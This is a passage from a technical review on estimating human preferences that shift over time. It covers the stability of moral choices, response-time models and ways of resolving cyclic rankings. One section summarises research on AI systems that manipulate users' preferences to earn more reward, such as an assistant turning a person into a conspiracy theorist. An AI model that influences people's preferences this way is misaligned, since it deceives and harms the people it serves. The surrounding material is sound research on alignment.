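*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller study of two groups, of 19 and 52 people, who completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. It avoided the problem of units by scaling every person's feature weights to the same overall length. Answers were still more stable when the utility difference was larger (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial questions). In the larger group, answers were at least 99% stable on questions where nearly everyone agreed and 86–88% stable on controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent.

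Those 52 people also had to confirm every choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Misclicks therefore explain little of the instability, although someone who misread a question would probably have confirmed the wrong answer.

### Comparing the models fitted to each session

Six questions say little about how a person weighs eight features, so Keswani and colleagues also fitted a logistic model to all the answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is

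(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two models would agree if each picked the left-hand or right-hand patient at random, at its usual rates. If the models agree on 80% of comparisons and each picks the left-hand patient half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the relationship was weak. The Spearman rank correlation between model stability and the time between sessions was −0.12, with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value overstates the evidence if the test treated pairs of sessions as independent, because one person can contribute up to ten pairs.

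Keswani and colleagues suspected that the average hid different kinds of change, so they split the participants at the median of each measure. This gave four groups:

- **Stable answers, stable models (147 people).** These participants relied on few features and concentrated further on the most important one as the sessions went on.
- **Stable answers, unstable models (49 people).** They also simplified over time, but started from more features.
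- **Unstable answers, stable models (55 people).** They used many features throughout, and their weights changed little.
- **Unstable answers, unstable models (153 people).** They used the most features, and their weights changed substantially between sessions. They also decided faster than the third group, so Keswani and colleagues allow that their answers may simply have been more random.

The evidence that the weights changed in the last group is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues summed the squared differences in feature importance between consecutive sessions and reported a correlation of 0.74 between this running total and the session number. A running total of squares can never fall, so it would also rise for a person with fixed preferences. The assignment to groups has a similar weakness because it uses model stability summed over consecutive sessions. Unless the sum is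 adjusted, it has two terms for someone who completed three sessions and four for someone who completed five.

### How much sampling error explains

Sixty answers are a small sample for estimating eight weights. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a second sample of the same size from the same population can produce a substantially different model.

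To see how large the effect could be, suppose a person has fixed weights on eight features that vary independently on a common scale, and that Bradley–Terry noise leads them to pick the less preferred patient in 13% of random comparisons. By a large-sample approximation, two models, each fitted to a separate session of 60 answers, would agree on about 88% of new comparisons. For a noisier person, who picks the less preferred patient 22% of the time, the models would agree on about 82%. Model stability would be about 0.75 for the first person and below 0.65 for the second, although neither person's preferences changed.

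Noise therefore lowers both kinds of stability. Noise alone would produce a positive correlation between them, and Keswani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65. In the largest groups, both measures are high or both are low, and this could to a considerable extent reflect whether people's choices contain little noise or a lot. Noise also affects the number of features a person seems to use, because the fitted weights of someone answering at random are meaningless but broadly similar in size.

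To partly control for sampling error, Boerstler and colleagues applied a perfectly consistent rule to the questions each participant had seen. In the larger study, the rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on through the features. Models fitted to different sessions of these artificial answers agreed on 88–89% of all possible comparisons, while those fitted to real participants' answers agreed on 80–81%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the artificial answers contained no response errors, and such errors in the real answers could produce a gap this large.

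The researchers were also surprised that models of two different people agreed almost as often (73–75%) as models of one person's separate sessions. That comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, and so had much less sampling error. The gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is probably larger than these figures suggest.

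### Predicting later choices

Keswani and colleagues next tested how well AI models predicted the participants' choices. One was a Bradley–Terry model in which a small neural network calculated each patient's utility. They trained a separate network for each participant on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of the pooled answers from all participants.

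The individual network's error rate was 0.16 higher in the group with unstable answers and models than in the group where both were stable. The gap for GPT-2 was 0.05. Keswani and colleagues report that GPT-2 did worse than the individual networks in every group, and that its error was 0.03 higher for the most stable people than for the two middle groups. They attribute this to the pooled training, which favours the population's typical weights over an individual's, even when that individual is consistent.

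Some of the 0.16 gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, and nothing indicates when, no model can predict that answer with less than 20% error. We would therefore expect a high error rate for an inconsistent person, whether or not their preferences changed.

Growth in the error over time is better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues trained the network on a single session and measured its error on the later ones. In the least stable group, the error grew significantly after training on sessions 1, 3 and 4, but not quite significantly after training on session 2 (p = 0.06). In their appendix, they also regress error on the logarithm of the number of questions since training. The table shows the coefficients converted into percentage points of error added each time that number doubles.

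| Group | Trained on session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stable answers, unstable models | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The error grew about as fast among people with unstable answers and supposedly stable models as it did in the least stable group, and most of the growth estimates for the most stable group are also positive. The growth is modest. For a network trained on session 1, the error in the least stable group rises by about 4 percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later question, while the gap between the most and least stable groups was already about 10 points at the start.

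### Which findings survive, and how to check them

Sampling error affects two sessions a week apart as much as two sessions a day apart, so it cannot explain why agreement between models fell with time. It also cannot explain why the error of an already trained network grew. These two findings are the best evidence in the study that something about the participants changed. Sampling error does not explain why models became simpler in the first two groups either, because each session had the same number of questions. However, practice may have made these participants' choices less noisy and their models look simpler as a result.

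The answers may still have become noisier without any change in preferences. If people tired of the task and answered more carelessly in later sessions, a model trained on earlier sessions would predict those answers less well. One could test this by training a model on the last session and predicting the earlier ones. The error should grow with distance from the last session if preferences drifted, but not if the later answers were merely noisier.

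The most direct control for the fitted models would be a simulation of people who don't change. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* used this method for learning experiments. It simulated 100 participants with stable parameters, generated two datasets for each, and tested how well the parameters could be recovered. One of the learning rates was only moderately recoverable. For the kidney study, each simulated person would have a real participant's weights and error rate and answer the questions that participant saw. The stability of the models fitted to these answers could then be compared with the stability of the real participants' models. The error rate should be estimated from answers to questions repeated within a session.

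Those repeated answers may be even more useful when analyzed separately. The 404 participants completed 1,662 sessions, which gives nearly 10,000 pairs of answers to the same question within a session. Keswani and colleagues pooled these pairs with the repeats across sessions, but they published the data, so others could separate the two and use Birnbaum's method to estimate how many preferences changed between sessions.

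Another check uses the order of the answers. It takes one of a person's answers to the same question from each of three sessions, and keeps only the cases where the three are not all the same. If answers are independent and their probabilities fixed, the middle answer is the odd one out exactly a third of the time, however noisy the person's choices are. If people change their minds and don't change back, the middle answer is the odd one out less often.

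Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, similarly asked people to judge the same six dilemmas, about sacrificing one person to save five, in three rounds about a week apart. Between the first two rounds, 14% of judgments crossed the midpoint of the scale. Most changes did not last, and the odds of a judgment shifting between the second and third rounds were about three times as high if it had shifted between the first and second. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma accounted for only about a sixth of the shifts. The pattern fits noise or fluctuation better than reasoned, lasting change, at least for those dilemmas.

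Temporary changes may have causes worth measuring. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, participants completed seven tasks over 12 weeks and reported their mood, habits and activities each week. Many of the fitted parameters varied with practice and mood, so some of what looked like unreliable measurement was real fluctuation. A short mood report before each kidney session would have let researchers check whether those choices also varied with mood.

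### Which moment's preferences to estimate

Even a perfect record of someone's changing preferences would not determine which of them an AI system should follow. Keswani and colleagues list the latest preferences, the earlier ones, some combination of the two, and an "ideal" preference that the person considers right. They think the right option depends on why the preferences changed. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, in which case their earlier, fuller deliberation is the better guide, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices are better. Methods that give older choices less weight suit people who are working out their preferences but would do harm if people were tired.

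Keswani and colleagues again see two possibilities for the people who kept using many features. If their preferences are still forming, an observer should ask more questions and wait. If they prefer to consider each case afresh, an AI system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies.

Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. But stated reasons may not be fully reliable, because in the paper's own data, participants with stable answers named more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

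The problem is harder when the system that learns the preferences can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her eat better. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

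Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which actions lead from one state to another and earn rewards. They let actions also change the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how the person evaluates events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. If no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the designer must decide which ones count.

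In their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, so the first step of influence scores −100. Once converted, he approves, and every further step scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Using his initial evaluations would prevent this, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one.

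They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Encourages making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
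| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | Limits the system, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | One set judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose it |
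| Unambiguous improvement | All of them, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | May allow only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. Designers must either accept a system that often does nothing or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the reward functions and how they change, so better estimation would not remove the difficulty. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but do not show how often it would fail in practice.

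In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) look at how preferences develop rather than at single moments. They want AI systems to keep that development free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. This standard would distinguish Alice's case from that of someone who learns to enjoy exercise. Applying it requires evidence of what people endorse, which a record of choices between kidney patients does not contain.

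The kidney study avoids the worst of these problems because no AI system was trying to influence the participants, though the questions themselves may have influenced them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often assemble a preference while answering. An observer can leave the choice of target open by estimating each session's utilities separately and keeping the dates. With five sessions of equal size, the standard errors are about 2.2 times as large as they would be if all the answers were pooled.

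## How the choice of questions and response times affect accuracy

Estimating each session's utilities separately leaves fewer choices for each estimate, so it matters how much each choice reveals. That depends on which questions the observer asks and whether they also record how long the agent took to answer.

### Which questions reveal most

In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between two equally good options contributes 0.25 to the Fisher information about their utility difference. At a difference of 4, where the agent picks the better option 98% of the time, a choice contributes 0.018, about 14 times less. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 100 choices if the options are equally good and about 1,400 if the difference is 4.

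An observer can often avoid such lopsided questions by using an option in between. If A's utility is 4 higher than B's and C's is halfway between them, splitting the same number of questions between A versus C and C versus B estimates the A–B difference with a third less variance than asking about A and B directly. But using too many options in between increases the variance. With three evenly spaced ones, it would be 44% higher than with the direct question, because the errors of four estimates add up.

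The best question also depends on what the observer doesn't know. To estimate how consistent the agent is, asking it to choose between equally good options is useless, since any agent picks each of them half the time. The most informative pairs are ones where the agent picks the better option about 92% of the time.

A perfectly consistent agent's choices among a fixed set of options reveal only how it ranks them, but an observer could measure how strong its preferences are by also offering gambles. Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility, ranks A above B above C, and switches from B to a gamble between A and C once the chance of A exceeds 70%. If C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, B has utility 0.7. If the observer always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, so ten questions locate the switching point to within a thousandth.

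### Simulated choices between gambles

Real agents are noisy, and some sets of gambles measure their preferences far better than others. In *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022) simulated agents who value an amount of money x at x^α. Agents are risk-averse if α is below 1 and risk-seeking if it is above 1. A second parameter, θ, multiplies the difference in expected utility in the Bradley–Terry formula, so agents with a higher θ choose more consistently.

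One agent had an α of 0.8 and the other 1.2, and both picked the gamble with the higher expected utility about 80% of the time. The researchers estimated α and θ by maximum likelihood from the 60 choices in each simulation. They ran 10,000 simulations per condition and compared three sets of questions.

| Question set | Selection rule | Average error in α | α off by more than 0.2 | Average error in θ |
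|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random amounts and probabilities | 46% | 72% of runs | 447% |
| No dominance | Neither gamble is better in every respect, and expected values are not too far apart | 21% | 42% of runs | 168% |
| Switching | The preferred gamble changes somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8 | 12% | 17% of runs | 76% |

An error of more than 0.2 in the wrong direction makes a risk-averse person appear risk-seeking, or the reverse. Such errors occurred in roughly 35% of runs with random questions. Several published experiments have used the no-dominance set.

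Random questions give poor estimates because in many pairs every plausible agent prefers the same gamble. Choosing that gamble reveals nothing about α, and choosing the other one pushes the estimate towards an extreme α or a lower θ. Pairs without an obvious winner can also be uninformative. Olschewski and colleagues give two such questions from the no-dominance set, on which a risk-averse agent (α = 0.8, θ = 0.12) and a risk-seeking one (α = 1.2, θ = 0.0188) behave almost identically, both choosing one gamble 74% of the time in the first question and 63% in the second. The parameters are identifiable in principle, but no realistic number of answers to these two questions would be enough to tell the agents apart.

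The two parameters can offset each other because a higher α stretches all the utility differences and a lower θ shrinks them. Their estimates had a correlation of about −0.7. The researchers tried four ways of standardizing the utility scale to break this link. With the switching questions, the best method was to divide each difference in expected utility by a measure of how widely the two gambles' utilities vary. This reduced the error in θ from 76% to 24%, while the error in α stayed at 12%. Rescaling all expected utilities to run from 0 to 1 also reduced the error in θ but raised the error in α to 26%.

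That second method has another drawback when preferences may be changing. Its scale depends on the best and worst gambles in the question set, so if the observer uses different questions in each session, θ can appear to change when the agent's preferences have not.

In simulations, asking 60 distinct questions gave estimates at least as good as asking 15 questions four times each, even for θ. The simulated agents had fixed preferences, and the fitted model was the one that had generated the data. Under those conditions the model already connects the answers to different questions, so repeating a question adds little. An observer who doubts either condition needs to repeat some questions, as Birnbaum advises, to measure how often the agent errs without having to rely on a utility function.

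More questions make the estimates more accurate, but the improvement is slow for θ. Estimating α with an average error of 5% takes about 180 switching questions. With the same number, the error in θ is about 40%, or 14% with standardization, and getting θ to within 5% takes around 900. If each session has 60 switching questions, the estimates of α are off by 12% on average and the difference between two sessions is off by about 17%, so a real drift in α from 0.8 to 0.9 would be hard to detect.

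### Decisions under uncertainty

The same principle applies when the observer cannot choose the questions and only watches someone make decisions. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone needlessly and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. The doctor minimizes the expected loss by treating every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. For example, a threshold of 0.2 means a missed heart attack is four times as bad as a needless treatment.

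If the observer knows each patient's probability of a heart attack, the probability at which the doctor switches from sending patients home to treating them reveals c. Clear-cut cases don't help, because every competent doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c from such cases alone.

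They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To be within ε of c with probability 1 − δ, the observer needs at most

log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p is the density of cases around the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

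Twice as many decisions halve the error here, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires four times as many. This is because the theorem assumes that the doctor applies the threshold without random errors, so every decision permanently rules out part of the range. The theorem also requires a constant c and an observer who knows how the evidence relates to the correct decision. Laidlaw and Russell allow systematic mistakes. If the doctor ignores some of the evidence and the observer knows which, a similar formula holds. If the observer doesn't know which, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² and the proof needs a further technical condition.

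A changing threshold makes the method fail by producing choices that no single value of c can fit. For example, a doctor who treats a patient with a 30% probability in January but declines to treat one with a 40% probability in June has either made an error or changed thresholds.

### What slow answers reveal

People usually take longer to choose between options that they like almost equally, so response time is evidence of how strong a preference is. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses response times to deal with fluctuations in utility whose distribution is unknown. Without some assumption about that distribution, choice frequencies alone do not even show which option has the higher average utility.

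Their example is a choice between $1 for certain and a 5% chance of $20. The agent values money at x^α, as in the Basel simulations, but α fluctuates uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The agent prefers the lottery only when α is above 1, so it takes the certain dollar 60% of the time. Yet the lottery's utility is higher on average, by 0.05, because it is much higher than the dollar's when α is high and only moderately lower when α is low. An observer who assumed symmetric fluctuation would wrongly conclude that the dollar has the higher average utility.

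Now suppose that the response time depends only on the size of the utility difference at that moment, and that larger differences always produce faster answers. Write D for the momentary utility of x minus that of y. The answers that arrive before a given deadline are those in which D is above some level v or below −v. If x is ahead at every possible deadline, then D exceeds v at least as often as it falls below −v, whatever v is. The average utility difference is

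average of D = ∫₀^∞ [ P(D > v) − P(D < −v) ] dv,

so it cannot be negative. The observer doesn't need to know the exact relation between times and differences, or anything about the shape of the fluctuation.

The condition is sufficient but not always met. In the lottery example, the fastest answers favour the lottery, which stays ahead until about 46% of the answers have been given, when the certain dollar overtakes it. Neither option leads at every deadline, so the observer draws no conclusion rather than the wrong one. When the fluctuation is symmetric, as in the probit and Bradley–Terry models, the condition always identifies the option with the higher average utility.

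With symmetric fluctuation, an observer can also use response times to rank two options that the agent never compared. Suppose the agent picks z over x 80% of the time. D is negative in the other 20% of choices, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average in another 20%. This second group is the fastest quarter of the choices of z, so the 25th percentile of the response times for z corresponds to D at twice its average. The observer calculates the equivalent time for z and y, using a percentile that depends on how often the agent picks z over y. If the time is longer for x than for y, x is closer to z in utility and therefore better than y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that comparing mean or median times would not be valid.

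### The drift-diffusion model

Most methods for estimating utilities, and not just a ranking, from response times use the drift-diffusion model. In this model, "drift" means the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of one option during a single choice, not a change in preferences. We call it the evidence rate, v, to keep the two apart.

Evidence starts at zero and changes at rate v plus random noise. The agent chooses A when the total reaches a boundary b and B when it reaches −b. The evidence rate equals the utility difference between A and B, and b measures the agent's caution. The formulas are:

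P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean response time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

tanh(bv) rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows from 0. At v = 0 the mean time is b². If the observer ignores response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with a utility difference of 2bv.

In the next table, b is 1. The last two columns give the approximate number of choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 in v when b is known. These numbers are based on the large-sample formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025).

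| Evidence rate v | Bradley–Terry difference | Probability of A | Mean time | Choices needed without times | Choices needed with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.92 | 127 | 108 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 238 | 131 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 1,415 | 207 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 10,136 | 301 |

Between v = 2 and v = 3, the probability of choosing A hardly changes, but the mean response time falls by almost a third. Response times are therefore most useful for strong preferences and add nothing at indifference. They also make the choice of questions less important. In this model, the information a timed choice gives about v equals its mean duration, so every question yields the same amount of information per second of deliberation. Easy questions are still less efficient in practice, because the agent also spends time reading each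 question.

### Three estimators

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear in the options' features, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while that of their own estimate grows only linearly. They first make rough estimates of the rewards and the expected response times, then use both in a second fit designed so that small errors in these rough estimates have almost no effect on the result. The main analysis assumes that the boundary and the time the agent spends on things other than deciding, such as reading, are known. If the boundary is unknown, the method recovers utilities only up to scale. They simulated all the response times in their experiments, including those for a dataset of image preferences.

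Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, use a simpler calculation. In the drift-diffusion model, v/b equals the expected choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the expected time. For a single pair, the observer can subtract the number of choices of B from the number of choices of A and divide by the total time. An agent who picks A eight times out of ten and takes 12 seconds altogether has an estimated v/b of 6/12 = 0.5. For many pairs, the observer fits a utility function that minimizes the average of

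(time × g² / 2) − (choice × g),

where g is the predicted v/b for that pair. This still works if the agent begins each choice leaning randomly towards one option.

Echenique and colleagues prove that the squared error converges at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of choices, when utilities are linear in the options' attributes. The error itself therefore shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, as it does without response times, so using response times reduces the number of choices needed without changing the rate of convergence.

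They tested the method on 100 people who had chosen between a smaller sum immediately and $10 later. After fitting a model to each person's first 100 choices, they predicted the remaining 40 or so. The predictions were wrong 6.3% of the time with response times and 7.5% without, a difference of about half a question per person. About 95% of the response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. Roughly 80% would if the drift-diffusion model were exactly right, so people's times varied less than the fitted model implies.

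Both of these estimators assume a fixed utility function. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate average utility when utilities differ between choices. They model a pool of anonymous people who each make one choice, but the mathematics also applies to one agent whose utilities fluctuate independently between choices. They multiply each choice, again +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time. The expected value of this product equals the utility difference v, whatever v is, so the average of the products over all choices is an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference.

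The weights depend on the boundary, which must be the same for every choice. An observer who doesn't know the boundary can estimate it from how often very fast answers occur, since a more cautious agent gives fewer of them. Echenique and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of average utility converges to the true value, but they acknowledge that the boundary estimate converges slowly. With the settings they used, going from 100 choices to 10,000 reduces the main bound on its bias by a factor of only about 2.8.

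### When preferences change during the experiment

Response times keep some of their advantage when preferences change. The table below shows what three methods would estimate if the observer pooled a very long series of choices. The boundary is always 1, and the observer knows this. All values are in Bradley–Terry units.

| Change in the utility difference | True average | True final value | Choices only | 2025 ratio method | 2026 weighting method |
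|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from 2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Steady drift from 6 to 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 3 |
| Switch from +4 to −1 halfway | 1.5 | −1 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.5 |

When preferences vary, the ratio method is biased because slow choices add more to the total time, so periods of weak preference count more. The weighting method recovers the average even when preferences drift or switch, because its weights are correct for each value of v separately. When utilities are fixed, the ratio method is the maximum-likelihood estimator, so the weighting method cannot be more accurate in large samples.

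None of the three recovers the final value. To recover it, the observer has to rely on recent choices, and response times can help a great deal. At a Bradley–Terry difference of 4, about 210 recent choices with response times are as informative as 1,400 without them. The observer also needs questions that stay informative as preferences move. A pair chosen because the agent was indifferent loses most of its information if the difference drifts to 4. The Basel switching set is less vulnerable to this drift because its switching points cover a wide range of α.

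Changes in the agent's speed are a more serious problem. Suppose v stays at 1 but the agent becomes less careful, so b falls from 1 to 0.5. The probability of choosing A then falls from 0.881 to 0.731. An observer who saw only the choices would conclude that the preference had halved, while one who used the ratio method and assumed that b was still 1 would conclude that it had doubled.

Using both calculations solves this. After the change, the choice probabilities give bv = 0.5 and the ratio gives v/b = 2. Multiplying them gives v² = 1, so the utility difference is still 1. With response times, an observer can therefore tell a change in caution from a change in preferences, which is impossible from choices alone. If v had halved instead, the mean time would have risen from 0.76 to 0.92, whereas the drop in caution reduces it to 0.23. The method works only if the noise in the evidence stays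 the same and the observer can subtract the time spent reading, which may also fall with practice.

An agent who gets faster with practice can also mislead an observer who uses the condition from *Time Will Tell*. Suppose the utility of A minus the utility of B switches from +1 to −1 halfway through, and the agent answers every question twice as fast in the second half. The agent chooses A and B equally often overall, but most choices of B come from the faster half. For every deadline, the agent therefore chooses B within that time more often than A. The observer would conclude that B is better on average, although the true average difference is zero.

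One remedy is to compare response times only within the same person or session. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest, treating faster choices as stronger preferences. It then fits one utility function to all the groups to predict both the choices and the order of their strengths. In simulations where speed varied between groups, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61–83% of the data. A method that assumed a single formula linking time to utility did worse than ignoring the times.

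Sorting within sessions removes changes in speed between sessions, but not a speed-up during a session. It also discards evidence that all of an agent's preferences became weaker from one session to the next, because the order within each session would stay the same. The method fits a single utility function, so it still pools choices from before and after any change in preferences.

Response times did not help Kaufmann and colleagues on real data, in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models. They suspect that the recorded times were too long to reflect the choice itself, because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and explain them. Ranking comparisons by how much four workers agreed raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model.

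## Fitting one utility function to contradictory comparisons

An observer who combines choices made while an agent's preferences were drifting may find that no utility function fits them all. Suppose an agent's utilities for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0 on Monday, so it chooses A over B and B over C. During the week C's utility rises to just above 3, and on Friday the agent chooses C over A. Each choice matches the agent's ranking on that day, but together the choices form a cycle.

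Asking each question many times doesn't necessarily remove the cycle. Suppose the agent rotates through the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, spending equal time in each. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so each of these choices has a long-run probability of 2/3. The log-odds of each choice are then log 2, and the three sum to about 2.08, whereas utility differences around a cycle always sum to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same probabilities to explain why one reward function may not fit the pooled judgments of many people, even if each person is consistent.

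People with unstable preferences seem to produce more cycles. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) studied 13 people with damage to a frontal brain region that helps to assess value. When these people chose once between every pair of about ten artworks, chocolate bars or gambles, 9.9% of their choices were cyclical, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. On a smaller set of pairs that they saw 15 times each, none of them significantly violated the model of varying rankings from Regenwetter's group. However, Birnbaum pointed out that people with truly cyclic preferences can also pass that test.

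### The fewest edits that give a ranking

niplav, who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways of turning such answers into a consistent ranking. Both start from a graph with an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beat. One method looks for the ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. Reversing an arrow counts as two edits.

In the Monday-to-Friday example, reversing any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle. Reversing the arrow between C and A gives A, B, C, which was the agent's ranking on Monday. Reversing the one between B and C gives C, A, B, the ranking on Friday. Reversing the one between A and B gives B, C, A, a ranking the agent never held. All three solutions take two edits, so the method does not determine which one to use.

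With more options, the best-fitting ranking can be unique and still out of date. Suppose the agent's answers fit the ranking A, B, C, D, except that D beat A. Reversing that one answer makes them all fit, and any other ranking requires at least two reversals. But if D rose from last place to first just before the agent compared it with A, the current ranking is D, A, B, C. Reaching that ranking would require reversing the two older answers in which B and C beat D, so the method reverses the newest answer instead.

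Finding the best ranking can also take very long. The program in an earlier draft by niplav, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, tried every possible ranking, of which there are 5,040 for 7 options and about 2.4 quintillion for 20. Faster algorithms exist, but niplav proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses Slater's problem, the problem of finding the ranking that reverses the fewest results when every pair of options has been compared.

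Several rankings often tie for closest to the data when some pairs were never compared. In the draft's 7-option example, which contains one cycle and many uncompared pairs, 49 rankings tie. Among all possible graphs with four options, only 5.6% have a single closest ranking. That figure understates how often a typical experiment would yield a single closest ranking, because most of these graphs have pairs with no arrow or with arrows in both directions. With three options and exactly one winner in each pair, six of the eight possible records are already consistent.

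### Splitting off the cyclic part

Hodge decomposition takes into account how strong each preference is, which minimal editing ignores. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applied it to rankings. The method splits the measured differences between options into a part that some utility function could produce and a remainder that runs in cycles.

Suppose the agent reports the differences in utility between options as well as its choices. On Monday it reports A − B = 2 and B − C = 1, and on Friday it reports C − A = 0 (to the nearest whole number). These differences should add up to zero, but they add up to 3. The method adjusts them to add up to zero while keeping the sum of the squared adjustments as small as possible. It therefore subtracts 1 from each difference, which gives a sum of 3, because subtracting 3 from a single difference would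 give 9.

| Comparison | Stated difference | Consistent part | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B − C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C − A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A therefore lies 1 above both B and C. When the data cover every pair equally, each option's utility can be computed directly as its average difference from all the options, counting zero for itself. This gives (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3 for A and −1/3 for B and C.

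The fitted utilities are unique up to an additive constant, and computing them takes at most on the order of n³ steps for n options. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. In the example, the squared remainders add up to 3 and the squared stated differences to 5, so 60% of the variation is cyclic and the ranking is unreliable by this measure.

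The fitted utilities don't match the agent's actual utilities at any point in the week. A was 2 above B throughout, but the fit puts it only 1 above. C was 3 below A on Monday and level with it on Friday, and least squares has spread this change in C's utility across all three comparisons.

Hodge decomposition and minimal editing can disagree even when both give a unique answer. In the earlier example with four options, if the only data are wins and losses, each counting as a difference of 1, Hodge decomposition gives A and B the same utility, and C and D the same lower one. Minimal editing ranks all four differently. Overall, niplav found neither method clearly better. On small graphs, minimal editing more often preserved the order within groups of options that the agent already ranked consistently, but either method can change that order. If every option in one group beats every option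 in another, minimal editing provably ranks the first group above the second. For Hodge decomposition, niplav has only checked this by computer.

No method can avoid such losses while returning only a few rankings. niplav proves this by stacking n three-option cycles. A maximal consistent part of this graph contains one arrow from each cycle, so there are 3ⁿ such parts, but a single ranking can preserve at most 2ⁿ of them. Preserving every part in at least one ranking therefore requires at least 1.5ⁿ rankings, or 58 for ten cycles.

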